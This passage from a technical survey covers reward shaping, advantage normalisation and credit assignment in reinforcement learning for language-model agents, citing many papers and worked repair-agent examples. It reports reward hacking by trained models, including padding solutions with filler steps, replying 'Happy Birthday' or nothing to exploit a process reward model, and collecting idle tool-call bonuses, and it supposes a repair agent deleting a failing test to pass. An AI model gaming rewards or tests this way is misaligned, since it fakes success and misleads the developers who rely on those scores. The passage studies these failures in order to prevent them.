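The useless placebo text worked about as well as the correct predictions, or better. Wang concludes that the extra updates steadied training and that the information in the predictions did not help. Without the placebo comparison, the rise from 42.9 to 68.6 per cent would have looked like evidence that learning to predict the environment makes a better agent.

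However, the method isn't a reliable remedy. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs on correct predictions collapsed to zero and the third reached 85.0 per cent. On WebShop, the two seeds scored 63.0 and 46.0 per cent against the baseline's 60.0.

#### How far the results reach

One author ran the experiments, using small models from one family, one kind of prediction signal and about a quarter of the usual training budget for ALFWorld. Most conditions have one seed, and the three baseline seeds range from 40.7 to 48.6 per cent, so the ranking of the milder fixes is uncertain. The evidence for the collapse is much stronger, because it recurred across eleven runs and the algebra explains why smaller coefficients didn't prevent it. Yu's experiments add a second case with a different reward and a different family of models.

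The runs also had a penalty for invalid actions, which complicates the explanation. The penalty was about as large as the prediction reward and went through the same division, and Wang did not record how much each contributed to the spread. The baseline runs had the same penalty and did not collapse, so the penalty alone can't have caused the failure.

### Other ways to combine the rewards

The simplest protection is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the three methods as differing in how they treat that standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO changes which groups contribute. In the all-fail example, skipping the division gives advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, far smaller than those from a group with successes.

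Two other studies support this choice for rewards that take many values. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 get the same normalised advantages as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and reports faster learning without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

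The division is useful because it gives more weight to rare successes. With it, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. Without it, the advantages are 0.875 and 0.5, so the rare success gets relatively less weight.

As a compromise, *TRiMS* subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With a batch standard deviation of 0.4, the largest advantage in the all-fail example falls from 1.34 to about 0.04. This stops working if nearly every group in the batch fails, because the batch's standard deviation then becomes small too.

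Another option is to compute the outcome and step advantages separately and add them. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) normalises the step rewards over all the steps in a group, multiplies them by a coefficient α, and adds them to the outcome advantage. In a group where every attempt fails, the outcome part is zero, but the step part has a standard deviation of about α, however small the original step rewards were. Wang's capped runs show that a shaping signal limited in this way can still slow learning.

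Developers can also change the advantages after normalisation instead of adding a reward. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each action with a map of routes taken in earlier successful episodes. Actions that don't match a valid route get zero advantage if the episode's advantage is positive. If it is negative, actions followed by many unproductive steps get a larger penalty. Because the method multiplies the existing advantages, a group in which every episode fails with the same outcome still gives no gradient. The method raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld by 16.7 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't guarantee policy invariance.

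Some developers want to learn from groups in which every answer fails. In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) use a model to rank the answers and add a rank-based bonus to the outcome reward. Normalisation would magnify those bonuses too, so they cap the advantage of any incorrect answer. A cap is also sensible for agents, since the best of four failed repairs may still be bad.

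### Implementation checklist

1. Place each shaping reward on the last token the agent wrote in that turn. The environment's reply belongs to the new state and should influence the score, but the reward must not go on the reply's tokens, which the update ignores. Don't add the shaping rewards into one episode score, because a correct potential will cancel.
2. Choose one scale and keep it fixed within each batch. The average that Xie and colleagues aim for, about a fifth of the outcome reward per turn, is a reasonable start when the algorithm uses a critic. With division by a group's standard deviation, lowering the scale gives no protection.
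3. Wherever an episode really stops, including when the context is full, set the critic's prediction to zero along with the potential. If the trainer only splits a long episode between two batches, keep both at the split, because the episode continues.
4. Find out exactly which numbers the software normalises: episode totals, returns from each turn or single-turn rewards. Then give it an invented all-fail group with totals of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and again with totals ten times smaller. If the advantages don't shrink, switch off the division or use the batch's standard deviation. Filter groups by outcome, never by shaped score.
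5. Log the share of all-fail groups and the size of the advantages inside them. Record the spread of the outcome rewards and of the shaping rewards separately, since their sum hides which one drives the update.
6. Watch the length of responses and episodes, which can change before the success rate does. In Yu's runs, response length fell before accuracy. Wang's warning rule required a fall in the randomness of the agent's outputs, prediction accuracy of at least 95 per cent and episodes at least 95 per cent as long as the limit. It flagged all three held-out collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Falling randomness on its own was a poor warning, because it also occurred in agents that were improving.

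## When intermediate rewards change what the agent learns

Many developers add rewards that are not differences of a potential, such as bonuses for each valid tool call, the right format, retrieving a useful passage, or steps that another model rates highly. These rewards don't cancel over an episode, so they become part of the objective. How much harm they do depends largely on how much reward an agent can collect from them without doing the task.

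### A bonus for every tool call

Suppose the developers of the repair agent add 0.05 for every valid tool call. The successful five-turn episode makes four calls before it submits, so it earns 1.20. An idle episode, in which the agent runs the same harmless command 25 times and never submits a repair, earns 1.25. Suppose this idle episode is one of the two failures in the group of four, and the other three episodes make four calls each. The totals are then 1.20, 1.25, 0.20 and 1.20, and GRPO gives the idle episode an advantage of +0.65 and each success only +0.54.

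The best policy is now to fix the bug and keep making calls until just before the turn limit. With a limit of 100 turns, this earns 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, while making idle calls to the end earns 5.00. An agent early in training may never discover that success adds to the total. If it solves 5 per cent of its tasks, the outcome reward contributes 0.05 on average, the same as one extra call. Discounting helps little. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that γ is commonly 1 for language models. Even at γ = 0.99, an endless run of idle calls is worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5.

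Rewarding the change in a potential removes this gain. In the repair episode, the potential is 0.30 after the agent reads the failing test. A command that reveals nothing new doesn't change the potential, so with γ = 1 it earns 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and 25 such commands also earn 0.

A bonus that the agent can collect only once is less dangerous, because a longer episode doesn't increase it. A single bonus of 0.1 for correct format can't outweigh a success worth 1. But a one-time bonus can still do harm, as the retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tested did in three of four comparisons.

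### Rewarding good habits

Developers may want to reward actions that are usually sensible, such as checking work before submitting it. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for a type of action can change the best policy. In their example, the agent makes one choice between submitting, which leads to an outcome worth 1, and checking, which leads to an outcome worth 0. Any bonus above 1 for checking makes it the better choice. Few real checks ruin a task, so a much smaller bonus can have the same effect. It only has to exceed the reward the agent loses by checking, which is almost nothing when the check is unnecessary.

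Yi and Song trained their own controller on task scores alone, with no reward for checking. On customer-service tasks adapted from the benchmark τ-bench, the share of episodes with a check before submission rose from 0 to 17.2 per cent, and the average score rose from 0.337 to 0.519. Forcing the original controller to check before every submission raised the score by only 0.001. Checks can't explain all of the improvement, since they occurred in fewer than a fifth of episodes. But the comparison does suggest that checking helps only in some situations, whereas a fixed bonus rewards it every time.

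### Process reward models and repeated steps

A process reward model scores an attempt's intermediate steps, not only its result. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about using these scores in training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics. A correct answer earned 5, and each step also earned its process reward model score, which was at most 1.

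The model learned to write many short steps, some only a word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146.42. The process reward model gave that solution's meaningless steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20 in the examples shown, but adding any step with a positive score increases the return.

Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

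min(score − η, 0)

Most steps then get no reward and bad ones lose reward, so the agent can't gain by adding steps. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards, leaving out the outcome reward, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. They add up to the first step's score of 0.9, so extra steps can't raise the total.

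| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.16% |
| With Clip | 30.30% |
| With Delta | 30.68% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for plain step scores comes from the first of five passes over the data because performance fell further in later passes. Both remedies prevented the damage, but even using them together improved results by less than one point over training on correct answers alone.

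Delta resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The return from a step is the outcome plus the step's own score, whereas a true potential adds nothing that the step can influence. The model can still gain by writing steps that the process reward model scores highly, but it can no longer accumulate those gains over a long solution.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

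Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, stop the accumulation by replacing the sum with a minimum. Their method, PURE, sets the return from step t of an n-step solution to

min(rₜ, …, rₙ)

for every step up to and including the worst one, and to 0 for later steps. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.8, and ten filler steps scoring 0.5 each would raise it to 6.8. The minimum stays at −0.6.

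Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on scores from a process reward model. When they summed the scores, the model's performance collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, it averaged about 30 per cent on five benchmarks, down from 39.5 per cent before training. The process reward model had scored planning steps higher than solution steps, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

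With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the best saved model averaged 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 for training on correct answers alone. Combining the step scores with known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of the combined method's lead came from one benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the three averages lie between 45.3 and 46.0.

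Taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run without known answers, the model began at about training step 270 to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model processes a solution from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum also favours very short answers, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

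The method suits mathematics better than agent tasks because one wrong step often spoils a mathematical solution, while an agent can recover from many mistakes. If opening the irrelevant file got the lowest score in the repair episode, that score would determine the value of the first two turns, and the agent would get no credit from the step scores for finding and fixing the bug.

### Scoring an agent's tool calls

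Search agents can learn to make too many tool calls or too few. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score each call from 0 to 1. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 labeled the training data, judging both whether a call was necessary and whether the agent had made it well. During reinforcement learning, each call earned its score multiplied by a weight α, and a correct answer earned 1. The agent could search up to five times per question.

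With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter agent, average accuracy over seven question sets was 32.75 per cent without the call reward. It rose to 34.93 per cent when the reward's weight, α, was 0.05, but fell to 30.56 per cent when α was 0.3. At the higher weight, the agent could earn up to 1.5 from five well-rated searches, more than from a correct answer, compared with at most 0.25 at the lower weight.

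The choice of what to score also mattered:

| What the call reward measures | Calls per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 3.96 | 31.07% |
| Necessity only | 2.82 | 32.29% |
| Necessity and quality | 2.75 | 34.93% |

Rewarding the agent for well-made calls, whether or not it needed them, produced the most searching and the lowest accuracy. This reward is similar to the bonus for valid tool calls in the repair example.

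With GRPO, the agents learned to make fewer calls. Later calls tended to score lower because they built on earlier mistakes. GRPO normalised all the calls in a group together, so many later calls received negative rewards, although no original score was below zero. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of first and third calls, averaging 0.9 and 0.5. The overall mean is 0.7, so a third call scoring 0.6 receives a negative reward even though it is above average for a third call. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping early.

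Ma and colleagues instead compared first calls with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on. This removes the penalty for calls made late in the episode. The average number of calls rose from 2.36 to 2.72 per question, and accuracy rose from 41.18 to 42.47 per cent. However, the method can also reward an unnecessary third call for being better than other third calls.

### When the designer wants a different optimum

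Sometimes a designer wants to change the best policy, for instance to reduce the number of searches or the cost of running the agent. A potential-based reward can't do this, because the savings would cancel along with everything else. The cost belongs in the stated objective:

success − c × number of searches

A search is then worth making if it raises the probability of success by more than c. If a correct answer is worth 40 cents to the operator and a search costs 1 cent, c is 0.025.

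*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar penalty. A correct answer received a reward of 1 minus a penalty for each search, and a wrong answer received 0. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and the agent can answer a question correctly 30 per cent of the time without searching. One search then increases the expected reward if it raises that figure above 31.6 per cent. The penalty should therefore discourage only searches that barely help.

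In practice, it discouraged many useful ones. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven question sets. The first agent's search count is estimated from the reduction that Lin and colleagues report for AdaSearch.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 38.1% | about 1.7 |
| Price of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 0.77 |
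| Price of 0.10 per search | 33.0% | 0.74 |
| Price of 0.25 per search | 32.1% | 0.67 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 |

A penalty of 0.05 per search is too small to explain the loss. By a rough calculation, the agent trained with that penalty would average 0.332 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.77) ≈ 0.32 per test question under its own training reward. The outcome-only agent would average 0.381 × (1 − 0.05 × 1.7) ≈ 0.35 under the same reward, so the penalised agent was worse even after accounting for the penalty on searches. On a set of questions that no model can answer from memory, the penalised agent chose to search only 43.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.5 per cent for the outcome-only agent.

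GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely cause. If four correct answers used 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whatever the size of the penalty per search. Without the division, the advantages would scale with the penalty. The division would also explain why a fivefold increase in the penalty changed the results so little. The training questions may have contributed too, since the model could already answer half of them fairly reliably without searching.

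AdaSearch trains the model without penalizing searches. It first trains the model to answer questions both with and without the search engine. It then measures how often the model answers each question correctly from memory and trains it to predict whether that rate is at least 50 per cent. If the model predicts that it is, it answers from memory instead of searching.

This gives up 2.1 points of accuracy to save about 0.6 searches per question, so it is better than the outcome-only agent if a search costs more than roughly 3.5 per cent of the value of a correct answer. The agent with a price of 0.05 is better than AdaSearch only if a search costs more than about 9 per cent of that value.

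Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, reward efficient searching only when the final answer is correct. A correct answer in the right format earns

1 + λₚ · (number of well-judged steps / number of steps)

where λₚ sets the size of the bonus. A search is unnecessary if the model gives an equivalent answer when asked the same query without the search engine. A step without a search counts as a mistake if its content is wrong. A wrong answer never earns the bonus, so the agent can't profit by giving up accuracy for efficiency.

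The researchers report that unnecessary searches fell to 2.3 per cent of all searches, compared with more than 27 per cent for earlier agents. Average accuracy reached 67.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, they used the same kind of automatic judgement to train the agent and to measure unnecessary searches, so the 2.3 per cent may partly reflect how well the agent learned to satisfy the judge. The agent can still increase its reward, within limits, by adding trivial steps. If λₚ is 0.4 and two of four steps are well judged, a correct answer earns 1.2. Adding four trivial but correct steps raises this to 1.3.

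Forbidden actions need a much larger penalty than wasted searches. If deleting a failing test raises the repair agent's chance of a passing score from 30 to 100 per cent, a penalty of 0.1 is too small to deter it. The penalty has to exceed 0.7, or 1.4 if the developers detect only half of the deletions. Making the test files read-only is safer than relying on a penalty.

### Signs in the training logs

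Developers should log verified success separately from every added reward, even when success is not part of the training reward. Cheng and colleagues logged success throughout the run trained only on step scores, so they could see it fall sharply at step 270 while the step scores rose.

| Sign | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Added reward rises while success is flat or falls | Episodes that fail but collect a large added reward |
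| Episodes lengthen | A positive reward for every step or call |
| Episodes or tool calls shrink | Penalties, search prices, or normalisation that makes later calls negative |
| Actions or phrases repeat | Steps that the scoring model fails to recognise as useless |

Intermediate rewards can make a model's reasoning longer or shorter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes mathematics models that added many correct but unnecessary steps and others that used extremely few, in both cases without becoming more accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, a failure that can't be detected from the success rate alone.

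Averages over all episodes can hide the first signs of collapse. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, wrong answers had long been longer and more repetitive than correct ones without causing a collapse. At step 361, for the first time, some answers that the checker accepted as correct were also highly repetitive or hit the length limit. Training collapsed at step 365. Scoring the repetitive answers as wrong hardly helped, because the model began repeating itself in ways the detector missed. Developers should therefore log length and repetition separately for successes and failures at every step, and save the model often enough to restore a version from before the change.

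Episodes can get longer or shorter without reward hacking, since harder tasks may need more turns and a better agent may need fewer. To distinguish these cases, it helps to compare the run with an outcome-only run on the same tasks and to read the failed episodes with the highest added reward, where an agent making 25 idle calls would be easy to spot.

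## Dividing the final outcome among the turns

Developers can give useful turns more credit without adding a reward. They keep the task's score as the only reward and change how the algorithm divides it. Most methods aim to measure how much each turn changed the chance of success. If V(s) is the chance of success from state s, and the end of the episode counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the share of turn t is

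V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The turns' shares add up to R − V(s₀), the episode's outcome minus the outcome expected at the start. With the critic's predictions from the first repair example, the shares are 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which are the advantages at λ = 0. Each share includes some luck from the environment's replies, which averages out over many episodes. The methods differ in how they estimate V or what they use in its place.

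### Running the agent again from intermediate states

Repeated continuations from a restored state, which can supply a potential, can also replace PPO's critic. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use them this way and keep the rest of PPO's update. From each intermediate state, the model generates K new continuations, and their average score is the value:

V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) · Σₖ R(continuation k)

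When the outcome is the only reward and γ is 1, the advantage of each step before the last is V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ). The last step's advantage is the outcome minus V̂(sₜ). Every token in a step receives that step's advantage. The algorithm uses the continuations only to estimate V̂ and does not train on them.

Suppose the developers of the repair agent run eight continuations from the state before each turn after the first, and 5, 5, 6 and 7 of them pass for the second, third, fourth and fifth turns. If the starting state's value is the group's average of 0.5, the five turns receive shares of 0.125, 0, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125. The zero correctly shows that opening the irrelevant file gained nothing. But eight continuations give estimates only in steps of 0.125, so finding the bug receives the same share as reading the failing test. The estimates are correct on average for any K, so the difference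 would emerge over many episodes.

The continuations add many turns. The group's own episodes already measure the starting state, but the other four states in a five-turn episode need eight continuations each, with four, three, two and one turns left to run. That adds 80 turns per episode, so a group of four takes 340 turns instead of 20. In general, the continuations take about K(T − 1)/2 times as many turns as the episode itself, where K is the number of continuations per state and T is the number of turns in the episode. With eight continuations per state, the multiple is 16 for five turns and 196 for fifty.

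Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, where a continuation needs only the text so far. With K = 9, a training step took up to five times as long as PPO's for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. The method still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one, because it needed far fewer training steps. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then 9 improved accuracy each time. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, so developers of agents could avoid most of the extra computation by estimating values only for the states around a few turns, such as the edit.

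#### Branching episodes into trees

VinePPO discards its continuations after scoring them. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train on them instead. Their method, Tree-GRPO, starts M independent episodes of a task. It then picks N random turns in each episode, continues from those points, and repeats the branching L times. This produces M(LN + 1) episodes. A branch starts halfway through an episode on average, so if a complete episode costs B, the total cost is about

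M · B · (1 + LN/2)

The paper's printed formula omits M from the second term, but the budgets in its experiments include it. With M = 2, N = 2 and L = 1, the repair agent's developers would get six episodes for the computation normally needed for four, which is about 20 turns.

Tree-GRPO computes two GRPO advantages for each episode, one against the episodes in the same tree and one against all episodes of the task, and adds them. Suppose a repair episode passes, and two more episodes branch from the state before its third turn, one of which passes and one of which fails. Within the tree, the advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. All three episodes share the first two turns, so the advantages cancel on those turns if the episodes are equally long. The within-tree comparison then assigns credit only to the turns after the branch, and credit for the shared turns has to come from the comparison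 across trees.

Ji and colleagues trained search agents with a budget of four complete episodes per question. The table shows the exact-match score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over four sets of questions that require several searches.

| Episodes and comparison | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Independent episodes, GRPO | 31.8 |
| Trees, compared only across trees | 33.8 |
| Trees, compared only within each tree | Training collapsed |
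| Trees, both comparisons | 36.8 |

Two of the five points gained came with the extra episodes alone, and the other three with the comparison inside each tree. Used alone, that comparison was unstable with three episodes per tree, but it reached 34.6 with seven episodes per tree and twice the budget. The full method also beat GRPO when GRPO had four times the budget and scored 33.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain at equal budget was only 1.4 points. These agents searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so restarting an episode only required feeding the transcript back in. A repair agent would also need a snapshot of its container at every branch.

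### Comparing episodes that pass through the same state

Episodes of the same task sometimes reach the same state without any branching. GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced, uses these coincidences. After running a group of episodes, it finds identical states and collects the actions that followed each one. Every action gets the discounted outcome of its own episode,

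Rₜ = γ^(T−t) · R

and a step advantage, A_step, which is Rₜ minus the average at that state, divided by the standard deviation there. The full advantage is

A = A_episode + ω · A_step

where A_episode is the GRPO advantage and ω is a fixed weight.

Suppose the agent reads the failing test first in all four repair episodes, so they all reach the same state before the second turn. In one episode the agent then opens the irrelevant file and passes after five turns, in another it opens the right file and passes after four, and in the other two it fails. With γ = 0.95, the returns at that state are 0.86, 0.90, 0 and 0, and the step advantages are +0.95, +1.05, −1.00 and −1.00. Opening the right file gets only a slightly higher advantage than opening the wrong one, and only because that episode was shorter. A clearer difference would require more episodes, with failure more common after opening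 the wrong file.

The method needs no additional episodes and no critic. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes these success rates from the original experiments:

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
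| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

Both environments have a limited number of rooms or pages, so states recur often. When no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO, as Feng and colleagues point out. The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as the same state. If states are matched only by the file being viewed, two repair agents looking at the same file would be treated as being in the same state even if only one had read the failing test. Requiring identical histories avoids this but leaves fewer matches. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a third of WebShop steps and 44.5 per cent of ALFWorld steps got no signal from the comparison when histories had to be identical.

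#### A milestone with the lowest score

GiGPO compares what happened after each action, so an action can lose credit because of later mistakes. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows an ALFWorld episode in which the agent completed two necessary subgoals and then failed. GRPO gave every action −2.50. GiGPO gave the step that completed one of the subgoals −4.00, the lowest score in the episode, because it compared that step with steps from episodes that went on to succeed. In a successful episode, GiGPO gave its highest score, +8.10, to an unnecessary detour.

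Those two episodes are illustrations from a paper that proposes a rival method, so they don't show how common the fault is. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar cases. On WebShop, two agents on the same product page correctly chose the "three meat" flavour and completed the purchase. The choice received 3.33 in the episode that took 8 steps and −1.51 in the one that took 23, because the slower agent later browsed pages it didn't need. In ALFWorld, four agents cleaned a pot that the task required them to cool. The agent that later succeeded anyway received 4.13 for the cleaning, and the other three received −0.74.

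*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) calculates how often luck reverses a comparison. Suppose that at one state, m agents take a good action with success rate p₊ and one agent takes a bad action with success rate p₋. The bad action gets a higher step advantage than the good one's average with probability

p₋ · (1 − p₊ᵐ)

If a group has seven good actions that each succeed 80 per cent of the time and one bad action that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the bad action succeeds while at least one good action fails. The bad action then scores higher than a good one. In most other groups it fails and scores lower, so the errors are largely noise that more data can reduce.

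More data of the same kind doesn't help when every episode has the same outcome. *My FAULT* (2026) proves that if all episodes succeed, GiGPO can compare only how many steps remained. If they all fail, it gives no signal.

#### Trusting the comparison only where it is reliable

AdaStep multiplies each state's step advantage by a weight between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the variation in returns explained by differences between actions. If the agent always took the same action at a state, that share is zero, because any variation must come from what happened later. If one action usually led to success and another usually led to failure, the weight is close to 1. In the shopping example, this weighting gives the same correct choice 1.07 and 0.35 instead of 3.33 and −1.51. The useless cleaning still receives 0.86 in the successful episode, because the episode-level advantage remains. Wang,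 Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 9.36 percentage points over GiGPO, with about 1 per cent more time spent on computing credit.

GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, instead sets the weight by how surprising the agent's response was. It divides the response's average negative log-probability per token by the average over the episode's responses to get a score cₜ, and then uses

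Aₜ = (1 − wₜ) · A_episode + wₜ · A_step, where wₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25cₜ, 1)

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* builds on the idea that a predictable response usually means the agent had little to choose between, while a surprising one suggests it had real alternatives. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 96.88 per cent, compared with 93.05 per cent for the best fixed weight. Success fell to 88.54 per cent when the researchers shuffled the scores among the turns of each episode, so it matters which turns get the higher weights. The paper reports one training run for this model, and the 96.88 per cent is the best of many evaluations during that run. The calculation took 0.09 seconds of a training step of about 372 seconds.

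#### Comparing episodes at milestones

As episodes diverge, they reach exactly the same state less often, but they can still reach the same subgoal. BEACON, proposed by Wang, Yan and colleagues, uses a program to detect subgoals, or milestones, from visible changes, such as the agent picking up an object. It cuts each episode at these milestones. Every turn before a completed milestone earns a reward, which grows by a factor of 1/γ with each turn toward the milestone. BEACON then compares that reward with the average among episodes that reached the same milestone and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

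Later failures can't lower this part of the advantage, but a turn's score depends only on its position. Suppose the milestone is finding the bug, its reward is 1, and γ is 0.95. The repair agent finds the bug on its third turn, and another agent finds it on its second. The repair agent's turns receive 0.90, 0.95 and 1. After subtracting the group average of 0.96, its first turn, reading the failing test, scores −0.06, while its second, opening the irrelevant file, scores higher, at −0.01.

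With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, BEACON succeeded on 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.1 per cent for GiGPO and 72.8 per cent for GRPO. On the longest tasks, it led GiGPO by 13.4 points. On ScienceWorld, a text game of laboratory experiments, it reached 45.3 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for GiGPO. Placing the cuts at random instead of at milestones lowered BEACON's ALFWorld success rate to 74.2 per cent, so the gain depended on meaningful subgoals.

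BEACON does more than divide the outcome, because it also rewards milestones reached in episodes that fail. As with any added reward, the risk is that agents will collect it without finishing the task. Success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4 per cent for this reason when Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the episode-level advantage.

### Critics that value whole turns

A learned critic can value a state that no other episode has reached and that nobody can restore. ArCHer, which needed about a hundredth of PPO's samples on Twenty Questions, learns Q(s, a) and V(s) with a whole response as the action. It trains Q towards

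rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

and the tokens of the turn receive the advantage Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ). Information about the outcome therefore has to pass through only five steps in the repair episode, one per turn, whereas a token-level critic may have thousands. The critic can also learn from old episodes. Turn-PPO (2025) applies the same change of unit to ordinary PPO, computing the critic's errors between turns instead of between tokens.

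The main doubt is whether critics for language models are accurate enough. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested PPO's critic on mathematics by running 256 continuations from each state and treating the average as the true value. At the end of training, the critic's prediction was within 0.05 of that value for about 65 per cent of states, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for VinePPO's estimates from nine continuations. The critic had more trouble ranking steps, and for most of training it picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same state hardly more often than chance.

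Explained variance, a common diagnostic, had not revealed this weakness in the critic. The critic explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance in returns, which developers usually take as a sign of good training. A critic can achieve that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a problem.

That experiment covers token-level critics on single answers, and the evidence from agents is mixed. In experiments by Wang, Yan and colleagues, PPO scored 54.4 per cent on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 72.8 per cent for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored higher than GRPO on ALFWorld (80.4 against 77.6 per cent) but much lower on ScienceWorld (24.0 against 49.1 per cent). A critic also needs memory, which came to 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model in VinePPO's comparison.

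#### Showing the critic what the agent can't see

SWEET-RL (2025) gives its critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as a reference solution. It can do this because the critic is used only during training. The critic is trained on pairs of episodes of the same task, adjusting its scores for individual turns so that the better episode gets the higher total. In code repair, for example, the critic could use the correct patch to identify that the agent opened the faulty file in its third turn.

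A critic that is given the patch can reward lucky guesses. If the failing test gave no hint about where the bug was, the agent had no reason to choose the right file over a wrong one, but the critic will still score the right choice higher. Over many tasks, the same guessing habit will be right in some and wrong in others, so the credit averages out. With few tasks, the agent may instead learn to open whichever files held the bugs in its training set.

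### Replacing the final reward with changes in a prediction

Another approach trains a model to predict the outcome from an unfinished episode and pays each turn for the change in that prediction. It goes back to RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2019, before language agents. If g(hₜ) is the prediction from the history before turn t, the turn earns

g(hₜ₊₁) − g(hₜ)

These per-turn rewards replace the final reward. Potential-based shaping uses the same kind of difference but keeps the final reward and subtracts the last potential. If both methods use the same predictions and γ = 1, they give identical rewards when the prediction after the last turn equals the actual outcome.

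Replacing the reward and shaping it give different totals when the last prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts 0.20 at the start of a repair episode and 0.95 after the agent submits a tidy patch, but the tests fail. The replaced rewards add up to 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the agent is rewarded for a patch that looked convincing but failed. With shaping, the total is −0.20. RUDDER prevents this problem by adding the remaining prediction error at the end of the episode, so that the rewards match the true outcome. With that correction, the objective stays the same however badly the model divides the credit among the turns, although a bad division can still slow learning.

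SPA-RL (2025) adapts the idea to language agents by training an estimator to give each step a contribution, so that the contributions add up to the final outcome. Like the method that Jia and colleagues analysed, it needs varied episodes to distinguish the steps' contributions. In the repair episode, contributions of 0.1, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 fit perfectly, but so do five contributions of 0.2, because both sets add up to 1. If the contributions on a new episode don't add up exactly to its outcome and nothing corrects the difference, the objective changes by that amount.

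#### Measuring progress by the gap that remains

When the training data include the correct answer, its likelihood can replace the learned prediction, as in TIPS and IGPO. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, change how the likelihood turns into credit. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the starting model gives the correct answer after k tool calls, plus a small constant. The value of that state is

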